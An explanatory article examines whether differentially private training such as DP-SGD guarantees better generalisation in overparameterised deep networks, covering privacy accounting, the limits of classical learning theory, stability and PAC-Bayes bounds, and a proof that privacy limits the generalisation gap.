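# Does differentially private training guarantee better generalisation in overparameterised deep networks?

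## What the claim says about privacy, generalisation and large networks

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard that limits how much a computation's output can depend on any single record in its input. In machine learning, engineers usually meet it by adding random noise during training, so that nobody who inspects the finished model can tell with confidence whether a particular medical record or photograph was in the training data. Generalisation is how well a model does on new data compared with the data it learned from. The two are connected because a model that would have come out much the same without a given training example cannot have relied heavily on it, so the model should behave similarly on that example and on a new one.

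In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) trained private neural networks on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and found that accuracy on the training images stayed close to accuracy on held-out images. In ordinary training, the gap between the two grew as training went on. They called the result "consistent with the theoretical argument that differentially private training generalizes well". Whether that holds for modern networks, which often have far more adjustable parameters than training examples, depends a good deal on what "generalizes well" means.

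### Training error, test error and the gap

A model's training error is the share of its training examples that it gets wrong. Its test error, or population risk, is the share of new examples from the same source that it would get wrong. Researchers estimate test error on examples they held back from training. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error.

Suppose model A gets 100% of its training images right and 93% of new ones, so its training error is 0%, its test error is 7% and its gap is 7 points. Model B gets 70% and 69% right, so its errors are 30% and 31% and its gap is 1 point. Model B has a much smaller gap but makes more than four times as many mistakes on new images. A program that ignores its training data and answers "cat" to everything is useless, but its gap is zero because, on ten equally common classes, it is wrong 90% of the time on both training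 and new images.

Real networks show the same pattern in milder form. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained an image classifier without privacy on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. It classified every training picture and 89% of the test pictures correctly, a gap of 11 points. Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, trained a private network with 13.2 million parameters on the same dataset. Its training error was 78%, and they could guarantee a test error of at most 85%, so its gap was probably below 7 points. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time. The two networks differ in design, so the comparison is only an illustration, but the private network was much less accurate despite its smaller gap.

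### What ε and δ promise

The formal definition compares two runs of the same training procedure on neighbouring datasets, which differ in a single example. Lampert and colleagues swap one example for another, keeping the dataset the same size, as do Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) in *What You See is What You Get*, a study of how private models behave on new data. Abadi and colleagues add or remove an example instead. A swap amounts to a removal followed by an addition, so the same privacy parameter gives a guarantee roughly twice as strong under the swap convention, as Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google.

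Call the training procedure A. Its result is random, because the starting parameters, the order of the data and the added noise are all random. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every set K of possible trained models,

Pr[A(S) ∈ K] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ K] + δ.

K can be any property of the finished model, such as "misclassifies this photograph". When δ is zero, the inequality gives these limits.

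| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | An outcome with 1% probability on S′ has at most this probability on S | An observer who starts at 50:50 between S and S′ can become at most this sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.72% | 73.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The last column follows from an interpretation of the definition given in *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017), under which the output of a private procedure can shift the odds between two neighbouring datasets by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 8 that factor is 2,981, which would raise 1% far past 100%, so the 99.97% ceiling comes from applying the inequality to the opposite event. At ε = 0.1, one example can hardly affect the outcome. At ε = 8, the definition alone rules out very little about any one outcome, though a model may depend on one example far less than the worst case allows.

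Ponomareva and colleagues nonetheless treat values up to 10 as a reasonable target for machine learning. They call only values up to 1 "strong", and these often greatly reduce the accuracy of large models.

The parameter δ allows for rare failures. In the worst case, a procedure that exposes each record outright with probability δ still meets the definition, and on n records it would expose δn of them on average. The usual advice is therefore to keep δ well below 1/n. Abadi and colleagues used δ = 0.00001 with 60,000 images, which would expose 0.6 records on average in that worst case.

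### One step of DP-SGD

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the computer uses a small batch of examples to compute the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the error measure (the loss) fastest. It then moves the parameters slightly the opposite way. DP-SGD is the differentially private version, and most deep-learning work with it uses the form that Abadi and colleagues gave it.

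1. Draw a random batch. Each of the N training examples enters with probability q = L/N, where L is the intended batch size.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the batch average, and this extra work is a main reason why private training is slow.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by dividing it by max(1, length/C). With C = 4, a gradient of length 12 shrinks to length 4 and keeps its direction, and a gradient of length 2 stays as it is.
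4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by L, multiply by the learning rate and subtract the result from the parameters.

With C = 4 and σ = 4, adding or removing one example changes the sum by a vector of length at most 4, while the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of 16. If 600 examples in the batch have gradients that all point the same way, their sum can reach a length of 2,400. The noise therefore mostly hides a quirk of one example but can leave a pattern shared by many examples detectable. The steps after step 4 don't use the raw data, and further processing of a private result cannot weaken its privacy, so the guarantee for the noisy gradients also covers the finished model. Theorists often study a simpler relative, DP-GD, which uses the whole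 dataset at every step.

An engineer sets σ, C, the batch size and the number of steps directly, then fixes a δ and uses an accounting method to compute the ε that these settings support. A larger σ gives a smaller ε. The clipping length C does not affect ε, because the noise grows in proportion to C.

Each training step uses the data again, so the privacy loss grows. The crudest way to track it is to add up the ε and δ of all the steps. Better methods exploit the fact that any given example is absent from most batches. Abadi and colleagues worked out a case with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. After 10,000 steps, their method guaranteed ε ≈ 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier theorem. After 40,000 steps, the figures were 2.55 and 24.22. Their ε roughly doubled when the number of steps quadrupled, in line with their theorem that ε grows with the square root of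 the number of steps.

The ε values of 1.26 and 9.34 describe the same training run with the same noise. A published ε is therefore an upper limit on how much one example can affect the result, and any argument about generalisation that starts from ε depends on how tight that limit is. A published ε can also be too low. The accounting assumes that each batch is a fresh random draw, but many engineers shuffle the data once and work through it in order. Ponomareva and colleagues call it common, though inaccurate, to report the lower ε calculated for random batches anyway.

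Much of the modern accounting runs on Rényi differential privacy, which Mironov introduced. It measures the distance between the two output distributions P and Q, one for each neighbouring dataset, with a quantity called the Rényi divergence of order α, for any α above 1:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E[(P(x)/Q(x))^α], with x drawn from Q.

The power α sets how heavily the average weighs outcomes that are much likelier on one dataset than on the other. A procedure is (α, ε)-Rényi private if this divergence never exceeds ε for neighbouring datasets. At a fixed α, the ε values of successive steps add. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) traces the idea to the need for this kind of accounting in private deep learning, which alternates random batches with repeated steps. A total of ε then converts to an ordinary (ε + log(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ) guarantee.

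When every step uses all the data, Gaussian noise with multiplier σ adds α/(2σ²) per step to the Rényi privacy bound of order α. With σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the best choice of α gives ε ≈ 1.2 for one step and about 15 for a hundred steps. Adding up the single-step ε over a hundred steps would give more than 120.

### What counts as overparameterised

A network is overparameterised if it has more parameters than training examples, and the word usually implies that it has enough to fit the training set exactly. Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier had 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 for every training picture. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per picture, that is roughly 103,000 parameters.

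The ratio of parameters to examples is still a rough measure. Zhang and colleagues also trained a plainer network with 1,735,178 parameters, nearly the same number as the better classifier. It also fitted every training picture, but got only 52% of the test pictures right. When they trained the better classifier on random labels, it again fitted the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance. The gap between training and test accuracy therefore ranged from 11 points to 90, though the number of parameters barely changed.

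The parameter count also does not show how much of its capacity a network uses. Lampert and colleagues' private network had 13.2 million parameters, far more than an exact fit requires, yet it got 78% of the training pictures wrong. Clipping and noise kept it from memorising data that a network of its size could otherwise fit. This matters because much of the puzzle about large networks concerns models that fit their training data perfectly, and private training often does not produce them.

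Some early evidence also comes from a network that was only just overparameterised. The MNIST network in which Abadi and colleagues saw the small gap had 60 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and ten outputs, one for each digit. That makes about 71,000 adjustable parameters for 60,000 images. Their CIFAR-10 network was larger, but they took its convolutional layers, which detect local visual features, from a network trained on a different dataset, and trained only the remaining layers privately.

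### Three readings of the claim

The vocabulary invites confusion. Zhang and colleagues use "generalization error" for the gap. For the philosophical study *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), "good generalization" means a small gap together with low training error and low test error. Other work uses "better generalisation" for higher test accuracy and nothing else. The statement that private training guarantees better generalisation can therefore mean any of the following:

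- the generalisation gap is provably small;
- the test error is provably low;
- the test error is lower than it would have been without privacy.

A small gap between training and test error means a low test error only if the training error is also low. The program that always answers "cat" has a small gap but a high test error. A privately trained model can also have a lower test error than an ordinarily trained one and still do badly, if the ordinary model is bad.

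Kulynych and colleagues argue most plainly for the claim about the gap. They prove that under any differentially private training method, including DP-SGD on deep networks, every bounded measurement of a model takes similar values, on average, on training data and new data. Their theorem does not depend on the number of parameters. They write that their results concern "generalization, not loss per se". Hardly anyone denies the theorem, but researchers dispute whether the gap it guarantees is small enough to be meaningful at the values of ε that people use. Lampert and colleagues describe earlier results, taken together, as "inapplicable or ineffective" for modern deep networks, and try to improve on them with their own guarantees.

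Fewer people claim that private training provably gives low test error for large models. Bombari and Mondelli (2024) come nearest in *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime*. They study random-feature models, in which a fixed random layer transforms the input and only the final layer is trained. The excess population risk is the private model's extra error over a non-private baseline, and they show that it shrinks towards zero under certain conditions on the amount of data. The private model then performs about as well as the baseline, so its test error is low only if the baseline's is.

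Ponomareva and colleagues give the usual practical counter-example. As of 2023, the best private classifier for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8 without extra data, while the same network reached 76.8% without privacy. They expect that a large enough dataset and enough computation can often close most of the gap.

People disagree most sharply about whether privacy lowers test error. In the master's thesis *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy*, Khatri (2017) proposed DP-SGD as a remedy for overfitting, reasoning that overfitting can come from learning too much from individual records. *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (2025) reports private models that beat non-private ones on some datasets, though these were simple classifiers such as logistic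 regression, not deep networks. In *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that DP-GD can beat ordinary gradient descent on a task they constructed for a two-layer network.

By contrast, *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025), which also analyses a two-layer network on data that mix a useful signal with noise, concludes that private training needs a stronger signal than ordinary training. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) finds that DP-SGD generally hurts test performance, especially on rare kinds of example. Shi and colleagues set out to show only that privacy helps on some tasks, and they accept that stronger privacy often reduces accuracy.

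## Why classical learning theory does not explain generalisation in large networks

Classical learning theory guarantees a small generalisation gap when there are many training examples relative to the richness of the class of models that training chooses from. Large networks are far from meeting this condition, yet many of them generalise well. Much of the appeal of the privacy argument is that it starts from the training procedure rather than the class of models.

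### A bound for every model at once

Suppose we choose a classifier before seeing any data and then test it on 50,000 random examples. Its error on those examples is an average of 50,000 independent outcomes, so it will be close to the true error. The chance that the true error is more than about half a percentage point higher is below 5%. This reasoning doesn't apply to a trained model, because training selects the model using the examples and may select one that fits them only by chance.

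Uniform convergence repairs the argument by demanding a guarantee that covers every model in the class simultaneously. Whichever model training picks, the guarantee then applies to it. For a class of N models, n independent examples and an accepted failure probability η, the simplest version holds with probability at least 1 − η for every model in the class:

test error ≤ training error + √((log N + log(1/η)) / 2n).

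The bound includes the term log N because the learner chooses among N models. Each model has a small chance of performing better on the sample than it would on new data, and the bound has to account for all of these chances together.

The CIFAR-10 classifier of Zhang and colleagues has 1.65 million parameters. Storing each as a 32-bit number gives N = 2 to the power of 52.8 million possible settings, so log N is about 36.6 million. With 50,000 training examples, the square root in the bound is about 19. The bound is correct but vacuous, because it only limits the test error to roughly 1,900%, and error cannot exceed 100%.

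Theorists have finer measures of capacity than counting parameter settings, and these also work for infinite classes. One is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the models in a class can label in every possible way. For fully connected networks of depth d and width h, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, quote a VC bound on the generalisation gap that grows as dh/√n, leaving out constants. A network five layers deep and 1,024 units wide has several million parameters when trained on CIFAR-10 images. With 50,000 examples, the formula gives about 23, although the gap can never exceed 1. Reducing that figure to 0.1 would take about 2.6 billion examples.

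Rademacher complexity directly measures how well a class of models can fit noise. Each training input gets a random label, +1 or −1, decided by a coin flip. The complexity is how closely the best-fitting model in the class agrees with these labels, averaged over many rounds of flips. It is near 0 for a class that cannot fit noise and 1 for a class that can match any pattern of labels.

Classical learning theory is sound, but its bounds have to hold for the worst possible data distribution, and real data such as photographs of cats and lorries do not come from that distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a hypothesis class is learnable for every data distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

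### The random-label experiment

The problem is more fundamental than loose constants, as the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues show. They changed only the labels and kept every training setting the same. Training took longer only by a small constant factor. The researchers had expected it to stall, or at least slow down a lot, because nothing a network learns from random labels can carry over to new images.

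The table gives their results for two networks with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and other explicit safeguards against overfitting switched off.

| Dataset | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% | 90 |
| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% | 40 |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% | 95 |

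In the ImageNet experiment, the network had to fit more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the pixels and replaced the images with noise, and the networks still fitted the training set. When they randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

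Any bound on the generalisation gap that depends only on the network, the number of examples and the training method gives the same value for both CIFAR-10 runs, because the runs share all three. That value must be at least 90 points to hold for the random labels, so it cannot explain the 14-point gap on the true labels. Bounds based on VC dimension fail for this reason, as do those based on Rademacher complexity, which the experiment suggests is close to 1 for these networks.

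The random-label experiment is also evidence against the idea that the models a network reaches in practice form a simple class, even if the models it could represent do not. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* explains why. If the models reached in practice formed a simple class, the gap between training and test error would have to be small on any labels. Test error on random labels is bound to be high, so training error would have been high too, but it was close to zero.

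Standard regularisation doesn't explain generalisation either. On CIFAR-10, adding random cropping and weight decay raised test accuracy only from 86% to 89%, so the network already generalised without them. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of its random labels. With weight decay, however, a smaller network, AlexNet, failed to fit random labels.

Classical theory also has difficulty explaining how test error changes with network size. In the classical account, test error falls as a model grows and captures more real structure, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In double descent, test error peaks around the size at which the model can just fit the training set, then falls again as the model grows further. Belkin and colleagues made the effect widely known in 2019, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces it back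 at least to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989 and reproduces it with a linear model. Past the peak, many parameter settings fit the data exactly. Least-squares fitting picks the one with the smallest norm, and that solution tends to depend less on any single direction in the data as parameters are added.

### When the class contains only the models that training finds

After the random-label result, many theorists tried to restrict the hypothesis class to functions the training algorithm can reach. Gradient descent never visits most settings of a network's parameters, so a bound could be limited to the region it does visit, defined for instance by how far the parameters move from their starting point.

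Nagarajan and Kolter first checked how such bounds change as the number of training examples, n, increases. They trained networks of depth five and width 1,024 on growing portions of MNIST, one example per step, until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a wide margin. Test error fell roughly as 1/n^0.43, but the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68 because the distances and norms in their numerators grew with the data. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, but a theory that predicts worse generalisation from more data is flawed in at least some ordinary settings.

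They then built a case in which no version of uniform convergence can explain generalisation. Each input has a short signal part and a long noise part. The signal part equals 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part is a vector of D Gaussian numbers with a squared length of about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step on n training examples. Its weights on the signal part become 2nu, and its weights on the noise part become the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

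Let D be about a thousand times n. On a new input, the signal adds 4 to the score in favour of the correct label. The noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of only about 1, because it is unrelated to the noise stored in the weights, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training input, the noise adds about 32 towards the correct label, because the sum stored in the weights includes that same noise vector.

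Suppose we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example but keep the signals and labels the same. The noise now contributes −32, the score falls to about −28, and the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong. But the reversed dataset was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

Uniform convergence therefore cannot explain why these models generalise. A uniform bound may exclude a small share of unlucky datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every model. If it excludes at most a quarter, some dataset always remains along with its reversed twin. The model trained on the first has almost no test error but 100% error on the second, so a bound on the gap between test error and error on either dataset must be close to 1. This bound is nearly vacuous even though Nagarajan and Kolter had narrowed the class as far as possible,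 to models that all predict new data almost perfectly.

They found the same pattern in a more ordinary network, with two layers and 100,000 hidden units. It learned to tell apart points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as the number of examples rose from about 4,000 to 65,000. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, which again produces a dataset as likely as the original. The network misclassified all of it. They conjecture that networks learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny wrinkles around individual training points. The wrinkles rarely affect new data, but they make a bound that must cover all datasets too loose to be useful.

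Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result covers only two-sided bounds on the generalisation gap, the kind existing techniques provide, and that uniform convergence may still succeed when training includes explicit regularisation. The result also doesn't contradict the classical theorems. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that uniform convergence can be necessary for a whole class to be learnable and still fail to explain why one algorithm generalises on one kind of data. Nagarajan and Kolter point to algorithmic stability as an alternative.

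### Stability of ordinary SGD

A stability argument depends on how much the trained model would change if one training example were different, not on the number of possible models. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) applied this idea to ordinary stochastic gradient descent. It defines a training method as γ-uniformly stable if, for any two neighbouring datasets and any example, the expected loss on that example differs by at most γ between the two trained models. Differential privacy is a stricter condition because it covers every possible outcome, not only the expected loss.

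If a training method is γ-uniformly stable, its expected generalisation gap is at most γ. Expected training error is the model's average loss on an example it was trained on, and expected test error is its average loss on that same example if another random example had taken its place in the training set. The two training sets differ in one example, so by the definition of uniform stability the two losses differ by at most γ.

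It remains to show that SGD is stable. Run it on two neighbouring datasets with the same random choices. At any step, the one example that differs comes up with probability 1/n. When it does, the two runs can drift apart by at most 2αL, where α is the step size and L is the greatest length a gradient can have. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and smooth, and the steps are not too large, the other steps don't widen the difference, and

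γ ≤ (2L²/n) × (the sum of the step sizes).

With a constant step size, the bound is 2L²α times the number of passes over the data. For L = 1 and α = 0.01, ten passes give a bound of 0.2 and fifty passes give 1, which is vacuous. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound.

Neural networks do not have convex losses, and there the two runs can drift apart even on steps that use identical examples. Hardt and colleagues get round this by observing that training usually proceeds for a long time before it meets the differing example. If the step size shrinks at least as fast as c/t, where t is the step number, the steps are already small by the time the runs begin to diverge. After T steps their bound is, up to constants,

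γ ≈ T^(βc/(βc+1)) / n,

where β measures how sharply the gradient can change. Take 50,000 examples and ten passes, so that T is 500,000. If βc = 1 the formula gives 0.014. If βc = 9 it gives 2.7. The guarantee is strong or worthless depending on how gentle the training is, and *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) objects that the worst-case constants that stability bounds need are not available for losses like those of deep networks. Hardt and colleagues point out that clipping gradients, which DP-SGD also does, puts a ceiling on L.

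Their theorem bounds the gap on average over training sets. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) strengthened an older bound that holds with high probability for a single training set but was useless once γ reached about 1/√n. The new bound is of order √((γ + 1/n) log(1/η)), where η is the probability that it fails. For 50,000 examples, γ = 0.005 and η = 0.05, the old bound is about 1.9 and the new one about 0.12, leaving out constants.

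Zhang and colleagues objected that uniform stability does not depend on the labels, because it is a worst case over all datasets, including those with random labels. Their training method produced a 90-point generalisation gap on random labels, so it cannot be uniformly stable with γ much below 0.9. The stability theorem therefore gives no useful bound on the same method's generalisation gap on true labels.

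Hardt and colleagues assumed short training with shrinking steps, so the experiment does not contradict their theorem. But the theorem does not explain why the networks in the experiment, which trained for many passes, generalised well on true labels. One response is to use a weaker notion of stability that takes into account the distribution the data come from. The weakest such notion is equivalent to bounding the generalisation gap, and Zhang and colleagues remark that it has been hard to use. Another response is to change the training method so that it is stable on any labels, as private training does. At a small enough ε, private training cannot fit random labels, so its training error on them is high and its gap stays small.

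### PAC-Bayes and compression

PAC-Bayes bounds keep the idea of paying for choice but charge according to the model that training actually selected. Fix a probability distribution P over models before seeing the data, the prior. After training, describe the outcome by a second distribution Q, the posterior, for example the trained network with a little random noise on its parameters. In a common form, the following holds for every Q at once with probability at least 1 − η:

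average test error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/η)) / 2n).

The left side is the quantity of interest, and the first term on the right can be measured. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. It is zero if training leaves the distribution unchanged, and it grows as Q concentrates on models that are unlikely under P. The remaining logarithm accounts for the probability η that the bound fails, and is about 9 for 50,000 examples and η = 5%. With those values, the bound exceeds the training error by 10 percentage points for a divergence of 1,000, 32 for 10,000, and 100 for 100,000. If P spreads its probability evenly over N models and Q is a single one of them, the divergence is log N, which gives the classical penalty as a special case.

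The bound can be larger for random labels than for true ones, because a network that memorises noise usually has to end up further from the prior. The prior must not depend on the training examples, except in a controlled way when it is learned under differential privacy, so a tight bound depends largely on guessing in advance where training will end up.

For a long time nobody could make such bounds useful for deep networks. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) revived an approach that Langford and Caruana had tried in 2001 on networks with two hidden units. By adjusting Q to minimise the bound, Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous guarantees for networks with millions of parameters and only tens of thousands of training examples. These networks were stochastic, meaning their parameters were drawn at random from Q.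 Wilson adds that the same method gave vacuous bounds when the MNIST labels were noisy, as it should.

Another way to choose the prior is to let P favour models that compress well, with each extra bit of description halving a model's probability. The penalty is then roughly 0.69 times the number of bits in the compressed file. With 50,000 examples, the simple formula above gives a non-vacuous guarantee for a network that makes no training errors if the network compresses to less than about 18 kilobytes. The CIFAR-10 network of Zhang and colleagues takes up 6.6 megabytes uncompressed.

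*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first non-vacuous generalisation guarantees at a practical scale, but calls them "far from tight". It estimates that a sharp bound for a network with 70% test accuracy would require compressing the network to 30 kibibytes, about a tenth of the size then achievable. Lotfi and colleagues obtained much tighter bounds in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). For a model with millions of parameters, they guaranteed a CIFAR-10 test error of at most 16.6% with 95% confidence.

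Lotfi and colleagues then turned to language models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gives non-vacuous bounds for models with over 800 million parameters, and these bounds improve as the models grow, contrary to what parameter counting predicts. However, they treat each document as one example, which leaves few examples, and they require compressing the models so heavily that they write ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an example instead, and extends non-vacuous bounds to models with 70 billion parameters.

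It is less clear whether these bounds explain generalisation. *Position* (2025), which criticises many generalisation measures as fragile, argues that the 2022 bounds are tight partly because they allow the compressed model a large training error, when the original network has almost none. If so, the bound may describe the compression scheme more than the network. The paper also found that the KL term barely changed as the training set grew, although a measure of the problem's difficulty should depend on the amount of data. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* argues that the KL penalty becomes small enough to be useful only after researchers tune the prior along the path that training took, so the explanation again depends on the details of training. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, deleting the noise weights makes it possible to prove a good bound for the remaining classifier,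 but they show that this bound cannot extend to the original one.

### Whether the older theory is enough

Wilson thinks the puzzle has been exaggerated, and writes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He recommends keeping a very large class of models and adding a mild preference for simpler ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias, whereas the classical advice was to restrict the class.

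Wilson's main example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that rises with the order of each term. On data that follow a simple curve, it uses mostly the low-order terms and predicts sensibly. On pure noise, it also uses the higher-order terms and fits every point. Neural networks are therefore not the only models that can memorise random data and still generalise on structured data. Wilson also reproduces the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly randomised labels, using a Gaussian process, a statistical method much older than deep learning. It fits all the training labels, and its accuracy on new pictures declines gradually as more labels are randomised.

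On this view, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity were the wrong tools because they penalise a model class for everything it could fit. Compression bounds and PAC-Bayes depend instead on the solution training finds, so a network's ability to fit random labels does not make them uninformative. Extra parameters can then help by making a network more flexible. They also seem to strengthen its bias towards simple solutions, since large trained networks often compress better than small ones. Wilson admits that why this happens is an open question.

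In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue that a soft preference guarantees a small generalisation gap only if it suits the problem, and that classical theory cannot identify which preference will. Their example is a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, known only to send 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these values, with equal numbers giving each possible value at 0. Most people would guess that the function returns its input, so that 0 goes to 0, but a certain cubic in arithmetic modulo 19 fits just as well and sends 0 to 9. Each belongs to a tidy family of 361 functions, so a preference for small families does not decide between them. A small class protects against overfitting but may fit the data badly, whereas a universal class with a soft preference can always fit the data but may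 overfit.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring models that a short program can produce from the information already available, and they prove that no predictor can do much better unless it already contains information about the data. Wilson also measures simplicity by program length, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. He thinks it is enough to say that real data and trained networks happen to share a preference for simplicity, whereas Ebtekar and colleagues think that preference itself needs explaining. Wilson has the stronger case on the narrower question of whether the random-label experiment defeats all existing theory, since compression bounds do give different answers for true and random labels. But these bounds are computed after training, from the size of a compressed file, so they are better evidence that one network generalises than that the next one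 will.

### Why no bound is tight everywhere

Proposed measures of generalisation have not done well in tests. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures with the generalisation gaps of over 10,000 trained convolutional networks. Some looked promising and others failed in surprising ways. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures across many experimental settings and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one setting.

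Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that some failure of this kind is unavoidable. For example, suppose any pattern of yes-or-no labels is possible for a set of pictures, and a model h is trained on half of them and fits that half perfectly. If h matches the true labelling everywhere, its error over all the pictures is zero. If the true labelling agrees with h on the training half but is random elsewhere, h gets about half of the unseen pictures wrong, for an overall error of about 25%. An estimate based only on the training set and h is the same in both cases, so it must be off by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them. The general theorem gives this figure for any class whose VC dimension is at least twice the number of training examples, and the failure affects a large share of the combinations of algorithm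 and data source.

A bound can be tighter if it also takes the training algorithm into account. For example, if an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same model, its training error is an unbiased estimate of its test error. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that, in the overparameterised settings they study, an algorithm that learns some sufficiently rich family of tasks well cannot have a bound that is tight for every data distribution. For certain tasks with 11 possible answers and algorithms that learn part of the family, no method can estimate the error to within 45 percentage points more than about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

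They concede that other readings of these theorems are reasonable. A bound can be tight for the network and data of interest without being tight everywhere, and Wilson's position requires only the former. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for large networks state which data sources or algorithms it is meant for.

In later work, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that algorithms whose built-in preferences make them unstable have no tight bounds, while algorithms whose loss is stable enough do. They require the bound to be tight on average over a fixed family of data sources. When an algorithm is stable, no single example has much effect on the loss, so the training error remains a fair estimate of the test error. Differentially private training with a small ε is stable in this sense for a network of any size. The 2023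 trade-off suggests that this stability may reduce accuracy where the tasks are rich enough.

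## The view that privacy guarantees generalisation whatever the size of the network

The stability of differentially private training is enough to limit the generalisation gap at any network size, and the proof is short.

### A proof by swapping one example

Suppose A is an (ε, δ)-private training procedure and S is a set of n training examples drawn independently from the same source. The score can be any function of a model and an example that takes values between 0 and 1. The simplest is 1 if the model gets the example wrong and 0 otherwise, which makes the average score the error rate.

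The proof starts like the stability argument for ordinary SGD. The expected training error is the average score of A(S) on a random example z from S. The expected test error is the average score of A(S′) on the same z, where S′ is S with a fresh example in z's place.

S and S′ are neighbouring datasets, so privacy limits how much the probability of any outcome, including the model getting z wrong, can differ between A(S) and A(S′). The expected training and test errors are averages of the two probabilities of getting z wrong, so the same limit applies to the gap between them.

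It remains to work out how much that is. Let p be the probability that A(S) gets z wrong, and q the probability that A(S′) does. The definition of privacy gives q ≤ e^ε p + δ. Applied to the opposite outcome, with the datasets exchanged, it also gives 1 − p ≤ e^ε (1 − q) + δ. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging yields

q − p ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1),

and the same limit holds for p − q. A score that takes values between 0 and 1 obeys it too, because its average is an average of probabilities that the score exceeds each threshold.

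Kulynych and colleagues derived this limit by asking how well an observer could tell from the model which of the two datasets produced it. The older limit, e^ε − 1 + δ, comes from the first inequality alone. With δ = 0, the older limit exceeds 100% once ε is above 0.69, while the new limit stays below 100% at every ε. For small ε, the older limit is about ε and the new limit is about half that.

They also proved that the formula for the effect of a swap cannot be improved. Their example is an algorithm whose dataset is a single yes-or-no record. With probability δ it reveals the record. Otherwise it reports the record correctly with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and reports the opposite the rest of the time. Changing the record shifts the output probabilities by exactly the amount the formula gives. The generalisation gap can be smaller, and is half what the formula allows if the record is a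 fair coin flip and the score is whether the report matches it.

The first inequality is also useful by itself, because it bounds the expected test error by e^ε times the expected training error, plus δ. For a model with 2% training error at ε = 1 and negligible δ, this bound is about 5.4%, while the additive formula above allows 48%. The guarantee for a private model with low training error is therefore much stronger than the one from the additive formula.

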